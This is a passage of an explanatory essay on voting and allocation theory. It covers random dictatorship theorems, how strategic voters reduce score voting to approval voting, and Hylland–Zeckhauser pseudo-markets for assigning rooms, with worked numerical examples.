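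Hylland assumed a version of citizens' sovereignty rather than unanimity. Citizens' sovereignty usually means that every option wins for certain under some combination of reports, and for a strategy-proof rule this implies unanimity. If *x* is certain to win under some reports, it remains certain to win as those reports are replaced one at a time with the reports of people who like *x* best, because each of these people would otherwise do better by sending the old report.

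Hylland and Nandeibam first prove the theorem for people with a single favourite, the case that Dutta and colleagues had tried to prove more simply. They then allow ties at the top and get what they call a weak random dictatorship, in which each voter has a fixed weight that can go to any of their tied favourites. Not every such rule is truthful. For example, if person 1 likes *a* and *b* equally, a rule could give person 1's weight to whichever of them person 2 ranks lower, so person 2 would swap the two on their ballot. In 2015, Brandl and colleagues still credited the single-favourite case to the 2007 paper, but the proofs by Hylland and Nandeibam are what support it.

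Their proofs also make two of the assumptions in the erratum unnecessary. A random dictatorship can choose only somebody's favourite, so it never chooses an option that everyone ranks last. If everyone has the same top two options, it never chooses anything else.

### A rule for people who are never nearly torn

Since the proof relies on utilities very close to 1, Dutta and colleagues asked what happens if nobody has such utilities. They assumed that whenever a person values two options differently, the two values differ by at least a fixed step η. With three options and a step of 1/4, a person's second choice can be worth at most 0.75. Hylland's theorem no longer applies, and a truthful and unanimous rule can give some probability to an option that nobody ranks first.

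Their example has two voters and three options. If both voters have the same favourite, it wins. If their favourites differ and both value the remaining option at 0.5 or more, that option gets a fixed probability *q*, and the favourites split the rest equally. Otherwise, a coin flip decides between the favourites.

When the remaining option is both voters' second choice, neither has a reason to misstate how much they value it. Replacing the coin flip moves probability *q*/2 from each favourite to the compromise. A voter whose utility for the compromise is *x* gains *qx* and loses *q*/2, so the voter benefits exactly when *x* is above 0.5. The rule makes the replacement only if both voters would like it. In the first section's restaurant example, by contrast, the rule that added up the scores could impose the compromise on someone who liked it less than the coin flip.

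The limit on *q* comes from a different misreport, in which a voter demotes their own favourite. Suppose person 1 values *a* at 1, *b* at 0.75 and *c* at 0, while person 2 likes *c* best, values *a* at 0.75 and puts *b* at 0. If both report honestly, the remaining option is *b*, which person 2 dislikes, so the result is a coin flip between *a* and *c*, worth 0.5 to person 1.

Person 1 can instead claim to like *b* best and *a* second. The reported favourites are then *b* and *c*, and *a* looks like a compromise that both people value, so it gets probability *q*, while *b* and *c* get (1 − *q*)/2 each. If *q* is 0.3, the lie is worth 0.3 + 0.35 × 0.75, or about 0.56, so person 1 gains from it. If *q* is 0.2, the lie is worth 0.2 + 0.4 × 0.75, which is exactly 0.5, so person 1 has no reason to lie.

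For any step, the person with the strongest motive for this lie has a second choice worth 1 − η. Honesty is best for them if

*q* + (1 − η)(1 − *q*)/2 ≤ 1/2, which simplifies to *q* ≤ η/(1 + η).

The table shows the largest possible *q* for each of three steps that Dutta and colleagues allow in their 2005 version. The last two columns give each voter's expected utility when both value the shared second choice as highly as the step permits. A coin flip between the favourites would give each voter 0.5.

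| Step η | Highest utility of a second choice | Largest *q* | Probability of each favourite | Expected utility under the rule | Expected utility if the second choice always won |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 0.500 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 1/4 | 0.750 | 1/5 | 2/5 | 0.550 | 0.750 |
| 1/8 | 0.875 | 1/9 | 4/9 | 0.542 | 0.875 |

The rule therefore responds to intensity, but the benefit is small. With a step of 1/2, the second choice wins a third of the time, but the voters are no better off because the second choice is worth only as much to them as the coin flip. With smaller steps, the second choice can be worth more, but *q* falls. The rule never improves on the coin flip by more than about 0.05, whatever the step.

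This rule may not be the best one for a given step. Dutta and colleagues wanted to find the highest probability that any truthful and unanimous rule could give to options nobody ranks first. They derived upper bounds for rules that also never choose an option everyone likes less than some other, but could not show that any rule reaches those bounds. They suspected that few such rules exist with four or more options.

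### What happens as the step shrinks

In the example, *q* approaches zero as the step does, and the rule becomes a coin flip between the two favourites. Dutta and colleagues set out to prove a similar limit theorem for every sequence of truthful and unanimous rules whose steps shrink towards zero. According to the theorem, each such sequence has one random dictatorship that gives the limiting probabilities for every combination of utilities at which the probabilities converge.

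The probabilities need not converge everywhere. If the rules in a sequence alternate between a dictatorship of person 1 and one of person 2, the probabilities converge only where the two people have the same favourite. The theorem also gives no rate at which the probability of second choices must fall.

To prove the theorem, Dutta and colleagues take a limit and get a rule that is still strategy-proof and unanimous. This rule is at first defined only for utilities that are fractions, such as 2/3 or 5/8, whereas Hylland's theorem assumes that people can have any utilities. They write that their proof of Hylland's theorem still works for fractions. That proof contains the faulty step, so the gap affects the limit theorem too, though the erratum does not discuss this effect.

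We can close the gap with a short argument that uses Hylland's theorem itself and avoids the 2007 proof. In any combination of utilities, the smallest difference between distinct values is above zero, so every rule with a small enough step applies to it. We can therefore define a limiting rule for all utilities at once, without starting from fractions. If the probabilities for some combination do not converge, we choose one of the values they keep returning to. These choices must use the same stages of the sequence for every combination, which we can ensure with a mathematical tool called an ultrafilter.

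Nobody gains by lying under any rule in the sequence, so nobody gains under the limiting rule, which also satisfies unanimity. By Hylland's theorem, the limiting rule is a random dictatorship. It matches the limit of the original sequence wherever the probabilities converge, as the limit theorem requires.

### What people feel and what a form allows

The minimum-step assumption is about people's true utilities, so using a form with only a few possible ratings does not satisfy it. On a five-star form, any two different ratings are at least a quarter of the scale apart, but the person filling it in may value two options at 1 and 0.99.

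Suppose the couple use the rule with *q* = 0.2 and treat one to five stars as 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1. Person 1 values *a* at 1, *b* at 0.99 and *c* at 0. Person 2 gives *c* five stars, *a* four and *b* one. The rule needs a single favourite, so person 1's most accurate ballot gives *a* five stars, *b* four and *c* one. That ballot leads to a coin flip between *a* and *c*, which is worth 0.5 to person 1. If person 1 instead gives *b* five stars and *a* four, *a* wins with probability 0.2 and *b* with probability 0.4, which is worth about 0.6. Gibbard's 1978 theorem already covers star ratings like these, because they allow only finitely many messages.

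Dutta and colleagues motivate the step by supposing that people cannot notice very small differences in utility. But someone who cannot tell whether they prefer *a* or *b* has two favourites, which their model does not allow. The example works only if everyone clearly prefers one option to all the others. That may be reasonable for very different options, but less so for two restaurants with nearly the same menu.

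Lederer's *Strategyproof Randomized Social Choice for Restricted Sets of Utility Functions* (2025) studies this condition for ranked ballots and any number of voters. Lederer requires honest voting to be best only for voters whose utilities belong to a chosen set. One of his rules chooses an option for certain if all but *k* voters rank it first, and otherwise uses random dictatorship, with each voter equally likely to be picked.

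For example, let *k* be 1 and suppose that 8 of 10 voters rank *a* first. A ninth ranks *b* first, *a* second and *c* last, and the tenth ranks *c* first. If everyone votes honestly, the draw picks *a* with probability 0.8, and *b* and *c* with probability 0.1 each. The ninth voter can make *a* win for certain by ranking it first. If this voter values *b* at 1, *a* at *x* and *c* at 0, voting honestly gives an expected value of 0.1 + 0.8*x* and lying gives *x*, so lying is better when *x* is above 0.5. With three options, this rule is truthful for voters who value their second choice at no more than half as much as their favourite.

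Under the same condition, Lederer shows that a more decisive rule is truthful. If more than half of the voters share a favourite, that option wins for certain, and otherwise each option that somebody ranks first has an equal chance. With three options, a step of 1/2 guarantees the condition, because a second choice can't be worth more than 0.5. If true utilities lie on a coarse enough scale, a truthful rule can therefore guarantee that the majority's favourite wins, which a random dictatorship does not.

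This no longer works when voters may be almost indifferent between their two best options. Lederer considers rules that never choose an option if everyone prefers the same alternative to it. If honesty must be best even for voters with utilities such as 1, 0.99 and 0, no such rule can guarantee an option a probability of being chosen much higher than its share of first places. With 100 voters, 60 of whom rank the same option first, the guaranteed probability cannot exceed about 62%. Choosing the favorite of a randomly drawn voter already gives that option 60%.

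## How strategic voters turn score voting into approval voting, 1978 onwards

A truthful rule that satisfies unanimity can make little use of second choices, even when people's utilities come in coarse steps. Another approach is to keep a rule that uses every score, assume people will exaggerate, and work out which option then wins. Economists have done this most thoroughly for score voting, which elects the option with the highest total score. In a large election, a voter who cares only about who wins should nearly always give each option either the top or the bottom score. If everyone does this, the election works like approval voting, which is score voting with only those two scores.

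### The case for each ballot

Under approval voting, voters mark yes or no for each candidate, and the candidate with the most approvals wins. *Voter coordination in elections* (Durand, Macé and Núñez, 2023) traces approval voting to proposals by Robert Weber in 1977 and by Steven Brams and Peter Fishburn in 1978. Its main attraction is that nobody has to abandon a favourite. Under plurality voting, where each person names one candidate, supporters of a candidate with no chance do better to vote for a stronger one, yet many stay loyal. In Florida in 2000, George W. Bush's certified margin over Al Gore was 537 votes, while 97,421 people voted for Ralph Nader (Laslier, 2006, *Strategic approval voting in a large electorate*). With approval ballots, Nader's supporters could have approved Gore as well.

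Brams and Fishburn also claimed that approval voting responds to intensity, since people are more likely to approve a second choice they like a lot, and that it makes strategic voting unnecessary. The second claim is true of voters who like some candidates equally and dislike all the others equally, because approving the ones they like is always at least as good as any other ballot. But a voter who values *a*, *b* and *c* at 1, 0.7 and 0 must choose between approving only *a*, which helps *a* beat *b*, and approving both, which helps *b* beat *c*.

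Score voting seems to solve this problem, because the voter can give *b* a score of 0.7. Supporters also call it range voting or evaluative voting, and the economist Claude Hillinger argued for it in 2005 as utilitarian voting. If everyone reports honestly, it elects the candidate with the highest total utility, with each voter's utilities scaled from 0 to 1. It also copes well with similar candidates, because a voter can give both a high score. Green-Armytage (2013) notes in *Strategic Voting and Nomination* that if voters rate everyone who might stand, not only those who do, a losing candidate cannot change the result by entering or leaving the race.

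### Why the best score is the top or the bottom

One ballot can change the winner only if two candidates are nearly tied for first place. Suppose *a* and *b* are nearly tied and our voter scores *a* higher. The ballot may then make *a* win instead of *b*, which is worth 0.3 to this voter. The chance of this is proportional to the gap between the two scores, because doubling the gap doubles the number of narrow leads the ballot can overturn. The same reasoning applies to the other two pairs, where the voter gains 1 if *a* wins instead of *c* and 0.7 if *b* wins instead of *c*.

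Let *p* be the chance that a gap of a full point decides the race between *a* and *b*. Let *q* be the same chance for *a* and *c*, and *r* for *b* and *c*. If the voter gives the three candidates the scores *A*, *B* and *C*, the expected gain from voting is

0.3*p*(*A* − *B*) + *q*(*A* − *C*) + 0.7*r*(*B* − *C*).

Collecting the terms for each score gives

(0.3*p* + *q*)*A* + (0.7*r* − 0.3*p*)*B* − (*q* + 0.7*r*)*C*.

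Each score is now multiplied by a number that the voter cannot affect. The multiplier of *A* is positive, so *a* should get the top score, and the multiplier of *C* is negative, so *c* should get the bottom one. The multiplier of *B* can have either sign. If it is positive, every increase in *b*'s score helps, so the voter should give *b* a 1. If it is negative, the voter should give *b* a 0. A score in between is as good only when the multiplier is zero, and then every score for *b* is equally good.

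Only the relative sizes of *p*, *q* and *r* matter. Suppose near-ties between *a* and *b* have weight 0.1, those between *a* and *c* 0.3, and those between *b* and *c* 0.6. The multiplier of *B* is 0.42 − 0.03 = 0.39, so the voter gives *b* the top score. If the weights are instead 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, the multiplier is 0.07 − 0.24 = −0.17, so *b* gets the bottom score. The table compares the expected gain from three ballots in each case, up to a common factor.

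| Scores for *a*, *b*, *c* | Gain when *b* and *c* are the likeliest to tie | Gain when *a* and *b* are the likeliest to tie |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 0.7, 0 (honest) | 0.603 | 0.221 |
| 1, 1, 0 | 0.720 | 0.170 |
| 1, 0, 0 | 0.330 | 0.340 |

In both cases the honest ballot lies 70% of the way from the ballot that gives *b* nothing to the ballot that gives *b* a full point. Scoring *b* at 0.7 is therefore like choosing between those two ballots at random, with a 70% chance of giving *b* the full point. A voter who knows which of the two ballots is better has no reason to cast the honest ballot instead.

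The strength of the voter's preference still affects the vote, but only through one yes-or-no comparison. For a voter who values *b* at *x*, the multiplier of *B* is *xr* − (1 − *x*)*p*, so *b* should get the top score if *x* is above *p*/(*p* + *r*). That threshold is about 0.14 in the first case and 0.89 in the second. If all near-ties are equally likely, it is one half, and the voter should approve every candidate who is better than the average of the three. Durand and colleagues prove that approval voting with three candidates always produces a threshold of this kind, whatever the expected number of voters. The couple choosing a restaurant in the first section also had a threshold, but it was always one half because their only alternative to the compromise was a coin toss.

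The argument assumes that one ballot is too small to change the chances of a near-tie, and that near-ties among three candidates are rare enough to ignore. It also assumes that voters care only about who wins. A voter who wants the published totals to show moderate support for *b* has reason to write 0.7.

### A rule based on the polls

Voters do not usually know the chances of each near-tie, but they often know who is ahead. Laslier shows that in a large electorate this is nearly all they need. A voter should approve every candidate they prefer to the expected winner and none they like less. They should approve the expected winner only if they prefer that candidate to the expected runner-up.

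Our voter should therefore approve *a* and *b* if *c* is ahead, because both are better than *c*. The same is true if *b* is ahead and *c* is second. If *a* is ahead, or if *b* is ahead and *a* is second, the voter should approve only *a*.

To derive this rule, Laslier supposes that each approval has the same small chance of going unrecorded, independently of the others. He reports that someone suggested calling this assumption the "Florida tremble", after the disputed count of 2000. As the electorate grows, the totals become so predictable that the leader is far less likely to tie with the third-placed candidate than with the runner-up. Any trailing candidate's likeliest tie for first place is with the leader. A voter therefore decides whether to approve the leader by comparing that candidate with the runner-up, and whether to approve anyone else by comparing them with the leader.

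His theorem requires a clear leader and a clear runner-up in the expected totals. In a large enough electorate, each voter then has exactly one best ballot, the one the rule describes. That ballot is honest in the limited sense that the voter never approves one candidate while leaving out another they like better.

In Laslier's model, a voter's ballot depends only on how they rank the candidates. Someone who values *b* at 0.01 and someone who values *b* at 0.99 cast the same ballot, because one near-tie is so much more likely than the other that the approval threshold moves close to 0 or 1. When there is a clear leader, strategic voters therefore reduce their scores to approvals, and those approvals reveal nothing about how strong their preferences are.

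Under this rule, everyone who prefers the leader to the runner-up approves the leader, and everyone else approves the runner-up. Their two shares add up to 100%, so the leader's, being larger, is above half. Any other candidate's share consists of the people who prefer that candidate to the leader, and it is smaller than the runner-up's, so it is below half. For each other candidate, a majority therefore prefers the leader. Political scientists call such a leader a Condorcet winner, after the eighteenth-century mathematician. Laslier concludes that approval voting elects the Condorcet winner whenever there is one.

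Strategic approval voting can be a large improvement on random dictatorship. Suppose the 1,000 voters in the earlier example, who all share a second choice, are replaced by 1,000 groups that differ slightly in size. Nearly everybody prefers the shared option to any other group's favourite, so strategic approval voting elects it, which random dictatorship never does. But strategic approval voting would also elect it if everyone valued it so little that they preferred a random draw.

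Laslier's conclusion depends on how he models uncertainty. In his model, errors in recording votes are independent, so one candidate's total does not help predict another's. In a model by the economist Roger Myerson, turnout is uncertain, so candidates with the same supporters gain and lose votes together. *Condorcet Consistency of Approval Voting* gives an example in Myerson's model in which a candidate whom more than half the voters rank first loses in equilibrium, where each voter's ballot is best for that voter given the others' ballots.

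Durand and colleagues used the same model with three candidates and found that such failures are rare. They proved that the Condorcet winner, if there is one, wins in at least one equilibrium under approval voting. They also simulated campaigns in which some voters adjusted their ballots after each of a series of polls. In these simulations, the Condorcet winner almost always won under approval voting but often lost under plurality voting.

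### Rules with the same extreme ballots

A theorem in *Preference intensity representation* (Núñez and Laslier, 2014) shows that the scores between the top and the bottom make no difference to the outcomes strategic voters can bring about. Núñez and Laslier consider rules that add up points, and define each rule by the ballots it allows. They call a ballot extremal if it does not treat all candidates alike and is not a mixture of other available ballots. On a scale of 0, 1 and 2, for example, the ballot (2, 1, 0) is halfway between (2, 2, 0) and (2, 0, 0), so it is not extremal. Under score voting, the extremal ballots are those that give every candidate either the top or the bottom score, apart from the two that give all candidates the same score.

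By the theorem, two voting rules are strategically equivalent in large elections if they have the same extremal ballots, up to a change of scale. Every equilibrium under one rule then has a counterpart under the other, with the same likely winners and the same beliefs about near-ties. Score voting with any finite number of grades is therefore equivalent to approval voting.

The proof replaces middling ballots with extreme ones. Suppose 1,000 voters of the same type all cast (2, 1, 0) in some equilibrium. The gain from a ballot is linear in its scores, so (2, 1, 0) is worth the average of (2, 2, 0) and (2, 0, 0). If either of those were better than the other, it would also be better than (2, 1, 0), which nobody would then cast. So all three are equally good. If 500 of the voters switch to (2, 2, 0) and the other 500 to (2, 0, 0), the candidates' totals are still 2,000, 1,000 and 0, so nobody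 else has a reason to change. Doing this for each type of voter in turn leaves an equilibrium with only extreme ballots. Approval voting allows the same ballots, with 1 in place of 2.

Strategic voters still cast extremal ballots when their points are limited. Under cumulative voting, each voter has a fixed number of points to divide among the candidates as they like. With two points, the ballot (1, 1, 0) is halfway between (2, 0, 0) and (0, 2, 0), and the only extremal ballots put every point on one candidate. Cumulative voting is therefore equivalent to plurality voting and has the same drawback, that voters may settle on the wrong pair of leading candidates. Núñez and Laslier show that any candidate can win in some equilibrium, except one who would lose to every other candidate in a two-way vote.

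The model of large elections comes from Myerson and Weber (1993). Its voters share the same beliefs about near-ties, and expect candidates with lower totals to be far less likely to tie for first place. The equivalence between score and approval voting applies to their sets of equilibria. An election may have several equilibria, so voters with score ballots could still settle on a different one from voters with approval ballots.

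### A committee of seven

Núñez and Laslier also show that the result fails in small electorates. Their example has seven voters, three candidates and scores of 0, 1 or 2. Three voters value the candidates at 6, 1 and 0 and score them 2, 0 and 0. Two others value them at 0, 6 and 1. A sixth gives 2 points to the third candidate only. The seventh values them at 0, 3 and 6, and gives the third candidate 2 points and the second candidate 0, 1 or 2 points with equal probability.

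Suppose one of the two voters who like the second candidate best scores the candidates 0, 2 and 1. If the other voter does the same, the first and third candidates each get six points, and the second gets four, five or six, depending on the seventh voter. Two times out of three, the first and third candidates tie, which is worth 0.5 to the other voter after a random tie-break. Otherwise all three tie, which is worth 7/3, so the average is about 1.11.

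If the voter gives the third candidate no points, that candidate has five. The first candidate then wins two times out of three and otherwise ties with the second, which is worth 1 to the voter on average. If the voter gives the third candidate two points, that candidate wins outright, which is also worth 1. The middle score is therefore better than either extreme, and the example passes the standard test of giving everyone a small chance of making a mistake.

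The linear argument fails because one ballot is now large compared with the gaps between totals. The first extra point brings the third candidate level with the leader, and the second also shuts out the voter's favourite, so the two points have opposite effects. Even so, finer grades may not help small groups much. According to the abstract of *Overstating*, an earlier working paper on the same question, a larger set of grades does not significantly change who can win, even where voters need not exaggerate.

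### How often exaggeration could change the winner

Green-Armytage estimated how often a false ballot would make a difference under eight voting rules by simulating elections from three sources. In the first, he placed voters and candidates at random in a space of political issues, and voters preferred the candidates closest to them. In the second, he drew each voter's utility for each candidate independently at random. The third used 21,474 responses to the American National Election Studies, which asked people between 1968 and 2008 to rate politicians from 0 to 100. Each survey covered 7 to 12 politicians, and he treated every possible set of three or four as an imaginary contest, which made 931 elections with three candidates and 1,553 with four.

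He started from honest ballots, with ratings rescaled to run from 0 to 1 for score voting. For approval voting, he assumed that honest voters approve every candidate they rate above their average. He counted an election as vulnerable if some group could replace the winner with a candidate they all preferred by changing their ballots while everyone else stayed honest. Under score voting, the group's best attempt is for everyone who prefers the challenger to give the challenger the top score and every other candidate the bottom score.

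Score voting and approval voting were among the four most vulnerable rules in the issue-space elections and the survey data. The others were the Borda count, which gives points by rank, and the Coombs rule, which repeatedly removes the candidate with the most last places. Plurality voting was in the middle. The two-round runoff and the instant runoff, which repeatedly removes the candidate with the fewest first places, were the least vulnerable. Across the eight rules, the simple strategy of giving the challenger the best position on the ballot and the honest winner the worst was enough in about 94% of the vulnerable elections from each of the two random sources, and in 97% of those from the survey.

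These figures count opportunities for strategic voting and assume that nobody responds. An example from Green-Armytage's paper shows why that matters. Of 100 voters, 49 rank a right-wing candidate first, a centrist second and a left-wing candidate last. Another 24 rank them centrist, right, left, 24 rank them centrist, left, right, and the last 3 rank them left, centrist, right. The paper gives only the rankings, so suppose that the 49 assign the centrist a utility of 0.6 and everyone else assigns their second choice 0.5.

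With honest scores, the centrist beats the right-wing candidate by 78.9 to 61. If the 49 give the centrist 0, the centrist drops to 49.5 and the right-wing candidate wins, so the election is vulnerable to exaggeration. But the other 51 all prefer the centrist. If they also exaggerate, giving the centrist 1 and the right-wing candidate 0, the centrist wins by 51 to 49 and the first group gains nothing.

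### Ballots that counted and ballots that did not

The survey answers in these simulations had no effect on who held office, so respondents had no tactical reason to distort them. The answers are therefore a reasonable guide to honest opinion, but they cannot show how the same people would score candidates in a real election. Most field trials of score voting have the same limitation.

French researchers have run several such trials during presidential elections, asking voters on the spot to fill in an extra, experimental ballot. *Who's Favored by Evaluative Voting?* (Baujard, Igersheim and colleagues, 2022) reports one from the 2012 election. Núñez and Laslier note that participants in earlier trials often said they appreciated expressing their opinions more finely than by naming one candidate. These comments are good evidence that people like the ballot, but the trials are weak evidence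 about exaggeration, because the experimental ballots did not affect the result and participants risked nothing by giving moderate scores.

Even so, the trials suggest that people differ in how strategically they use a scale. In *Some regrettable grading scale effects under different versions of evaluative voting*, Baujard, Igersheim and Lebon (2021) found that longer scales give different weights to the votes of otherwise equal people, depending on how inclined they are to vote strategically. Suppose two people both value *a*, *b* and *c* at 1, 0.7 and 0, in a close race between *a* and *b*. If one scores honestly and the other gives *b* a 0, the honest ballot adds 0.3 to *a*'s lead and the strategic one adds 1. They concluded that this unequal treatment, and the advantage that longer scales give to minor candidates, must be weighed against the benefit of letting people express themselves.

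According to Durand and colleagues, the citizens of Fargo, North Dakota, adopted approval voting in 2018 and used it in a public election in June 2020, and 68.15% of voters in St. Louis, Missouri, supported a similar change that November. But approval ballots cannot show whether voters exaggerate their scores, because they offer nothing between the top and the bottom. A better test would be an election with real consequences and a longer scale. The Bavarian branch of Germany's Pirate Party, for example, has used scores from 0 to 10 to fill places on its list of parliamentary candidates. If members mostly chose 0 and 10 in such a vote, that would directly support the theory.

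The theory also predicts that voters will act on the chance of a near-tie, but some do not. In Florida in 2000, tens of thousands of people voted for a candidate who could not win, even though the race was close enough for their votes to change the result. Some voters therefore express an opinion rather than try to affect the result. In a score election, they would presumably still give honest scores, and strategic voters would have more influence than them.

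### Does strategic voting lower welfare?

In the example above, the centrist won whether voters scored honestly or both groups exaggerated. If the 49 supporters of the right-wing candidate valued the centrist at 0.1 instead of 0.6, honest scores would elect the right-wing candidate by 61 to 54.4. But the rankings would not change, so if everyone exaggerated, the centrist would still win by 51 to 49.

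| How the 49 value the centrist | Honest totals (centrist, right) | Honest winner | Totals if all exaggerate | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 78.9, 61 | centrist | 51, 49 | centrist |
| 0.1 | 54.4, 61 | right | 51, 49 | centrist |

The exaggerated ballots are the same whether a minority finds the compromise acceptable or almost as bad as the worst outcome. They reduce the group's sum of rescaled utilities by 6.6 points out of 61 in the second case and do not reduce it in the first.

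The philosopher Aki Lehtinen thinks that examples like this make strategic voting look worse than it is. In *The welfare consequences of strategic behaviour under approval and plurality voting* (2008), he simulated 2,000 elections, each with 2,001 voters and three candidates, for each combination of assumptions. Each voter had a noisy impression of the candidates' support, used it to estimate the chances of near-ties, and approved every candidate whose multiplier was positive, as in the calculation above. He counted how often the candidate with the highest combined utility won.

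Each voter still either approved a second choice or did not. But voters had different impressions of the race and therefore different thresholds, so the number who approved a candidate depended on how much they liked that candidate, and the totals reflected an intensity that individual ballots did not show. In one set of elections, people who ranked *x* second valued it between 0 and 1 but always above 0.5, those who ranked *y* second valued it between 0 and 0.5, and those who ranked *z* second could value it anywhere from 0 to 1. About 87% of the first group approved their second choice, compared with 12% of the second group and about 50% of the third.

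Approval voting's success rate at electing the candidate with the highest combined utility was often close to 100% in these elections, whether voters were strategic or simply approved everyone they valued above their average. Under plurality voting, strategic behaviour significantly raised the success rate. An honest plurality ballot records only a first choice, so a voter who switches from a favourite with no chance to a well-liked second choice supplies some of the missing information. Strategic behaviour was still relatively beneficial when Lehtinen stretched some voters' utility scales and shrank others'. He concludes that researchers should ask how much good or harm manipulation does instead of ranking voting rules by how easily people can manipulate them.

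The mechanism worked badly in some of Lehtinen's own simulations. When voters' impressions reflected how strongly people felt, supporters of *y* could see that it was trailing. Almost all of them then approved their second choice, however little they liked it, and *z* sometimes beat *x*. The success rate recovered once Lehtinen assumed that people do not support a second choice worth less than about 0.2 to them. Results were also poorer when voters were extremely sure of their impressions. In about 42% of those elections, the computed chance of every near-tie was exactly zero, and voters approved only their favourite. Lehtinen considers that much confidence unrealistic, and warns that his program's rounding of tiny probabilities may explain part of the effect.

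We would expect the first failure from Laslier's rule, because when voters can tell who is ahead, their ballots depend on their beliefs and hardly at all on the size of their utilities. Lehtinen's voters were equally likely to have any ranking, which, as he says, makes his elections closer than most real ones. Intensity can affect ballots when the race is close and voters are uncertain, but it has very little effect when there is a clear leader and a clear runner-up. How much ballots still reflect intensity when voters exaggerate therefore depends on how uncertain the voters are, and the two models make opposite assumptions about that.

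They also use different standards of success. Laslier treats electing the Condorcet winner as a virtue of approval voting. Lehtinen argues that the candidate with the highest combined utility should win, even when someone else is the Condorcet winner. In his approval elections, the Condorcet winner won relatively seldom when intensities varied a lot between groups. In the table's second case, the centrist should win by Laslier's standard and the right-wing candidate by Lehtinen's.

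The defence of strategic voting is weaker for score voting. Plurality and approval ballots leave out information even when voters are honest, so strategic voting can add some. An honest score ballot already contains the voter's full rescaled utilities, so the candidate with the highest total has, by definition, the highest combined utility on that scale. Exaggeration can therefore match the honest result but never improve on it. Lehtinen's measure is slightly different because he adds up utilities without rescaling them, so honest scores would sometimes fail to elect the best candidate by his measure too.

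In the simulated campaigns of Durand and colleagues, strategic approval voting gave better results than plurality voting on voters' combined utility, the utility of the worst-off voters and that of the best-off. It kept this advantage when a fixed share of voters ignored the polls and simply expressed their preferences. Even if strategic voters turn score voting into approval voting, it may still be better than the rules most electorates use.

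A separate dispute, over whether the change makes voters less honest, began with approval voting itself. A voter with utilities of 1, 0.7 and 0 can approve only *a*, or both *a* and *b*, and neither ballot misstates the ranking. The political scientist Richard Niemi argued in 1984 that this freedom "almost begs the voter to think and behave strategically", and Brams and Fishburn replied the following year. Laslier's result weakens Niemi's objection, since the strategic ballot in a large electorate is sincere and easy to work out from the polls. On a score ballot, the same voter has only one honest rating for *b*, and it is almost never the best one strategically.

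## Allocating rooms and other goods without money, 1979 to 2025

An election gives everybody the same winner, but when a college hands out rooms, each student gets a different one. Economists call such things private goods, and usually assume that people care only about what they get themselves. Hylland's voting theorem does not apply to private goods, because it assumes that each person has a single favourite outcome. Three rooms can be assigned to three people in six ways, and two of the six give any particular person the room they like best, so everybody has a tie for first place. Olson (1991) points out in *Dominant and Nash Strategy Mechanisms for the Assignment Problem* that, for the same reason, the usual proofs of the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem do not cover this case. A rule for private goods might therefore be able to reward honesty and still use strength of preference.

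### What intensity is worth

Suppose three people must divide rooms *a*, *b* and *c*, and all rank the rooms in that order. Person 1 values the rooms at 1, 0.8 and 0, while persons 2 and 3 value them at 1, 0.2 and 0. A simple truthful method is to draw an order at random and let people choose in turn. Since all three rank the rooms the same way, each person gets each room with probability 1/3. This is worth 0.6 on average to person 1 and 0.4 to each of the others.

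Suppose that person 1 takes *b*, while persons 2 and 3 toss a coin for *a* and the loser takes *c*. Person 1 gets 0.8 and the others get 0.5 each. All three gain, so nobody has to decide whose units count for more. But the rankings alone are not enough to establish that everyone gains. If person 1 valued *b* at 0.4, their ranking would be the same, but they would lose by taking *b*, because the random order would be worth about 0.47 to them.

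When people choose rooms in random order, no exchange afterwards would benefit everyone involved. Hylland and Zeckhauser (1979), in *The Efficient Allocation of Individuals to Positions*, also require the lotteries to be efficient before the draw, meaning that no other set of lotteries would raise someone's expected utility without lowering someone else's.

The college could collect scores and give *b* to whoever rates it highest, but people would then have the same reason to misreport as the couple choosing a restaurant.

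### A market in artificial money

Hylland and Zeckhauser took up the problem partly because Harvard College had to assign first-year students to its residential houses. In 1977 Harvard began to fill each house with students who had listed it first, and turned to second choices only after all the first choices. A student whose favourite house was popular could do better by listing a less popular second choice first, and administrators believed that many did.

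The alternative that Hylland and Zeckhauser proposed is a pseudo-market, in which people buy chances of getting a room with money that has no other use. It works as follows:

1. Everyone reports a utility for each room and receives the same budget, say 1 unit of artificial money.
2. The college sets a price for each room. At a price of 2, a 50% chance of the room costs 1.
3. A computer buys each person the lottery with the highest expected utility that their budget allows, given that their probabilities must add up to 1. If several lotteries are equally good, it buys the cheapest.
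4. The college adjusts the prices until the probabilities sold for each room add up to the number of places in it. This is market clearing.
5. A draw turns the probabilities into an actual assignment.

In the example, prices of 2 for *a*, 1 for *b* and 0 for *c* clear the market. Person 1 can afford either *b* for certain, worth 0.8, or a half chance of *a* with *c* otherwise, worth 0.5, and so buys *b*. The others value *b* at only 0.2, so each of them buys a half chance of *a* with *c* otherwise. The result is the arrangement that made everybody better off.

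The prices also explain why the result is efficient. If another assignment gave person 1 a better lottery, person 1 could not have afforded that lottery. All assignments use the same rooms, so they have the same total cost at these prices, and someone else must get a cheaper lottery than before. That person could have bought the cheaper lottery but didn't, so they are worse off with it. Equal budgets also rule out envy because, as Becker, Brandt and Rammohan (2026) put it in *Efficient and Envy-free Random Assignment Beyond Expected Utility*, everyone could have afforded everyone else's lottery.

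A single draw must assign all the rooms, because two people flipping separate coins might both win *a*. In the example, one coin is enough. For more complicated probabilities, Hylland and Zeckhauser describe a procedure that shifts probability between people in random steps until each person has one room, without changing anybody's overall chances.

Finding the prices is difficult because raising the price of an oversubscribed room can make it more oversubscribed. Suppose *a* costs 2, *b* costs 0.5, and someone spends a budget of 1 on a mixture that gives them *b* with probability 2/3. If the price of *b* rises to 0.75, they can afford less of *a*, and their probability of getting *b* rises to 0.8. Hylland and Zeckhauser proved that clearing prices always exist and adapted a known algorithm to approximate the outcome. Economists and computer scientists were still studying the computation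 in *Settling the Complexity of Hylland–Zeckhauser Equilibria* (2026).

There may also be several sets of clearing prices. In the example, prices of 2.5, 0.5 and 0 also clear the market. Person 1 then buys a quarter of *a* and three quarters of *b*, worth 0.85. The others each get *a* with probability 3/8, *b* with probability 1/8 and *c* with probability 1/2, worth 0.4, which is no better than a random order. Both outcomes are efficient, but person 1 prefers this one and the other two people prefer the earlier one.

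### When a false report moves the prices

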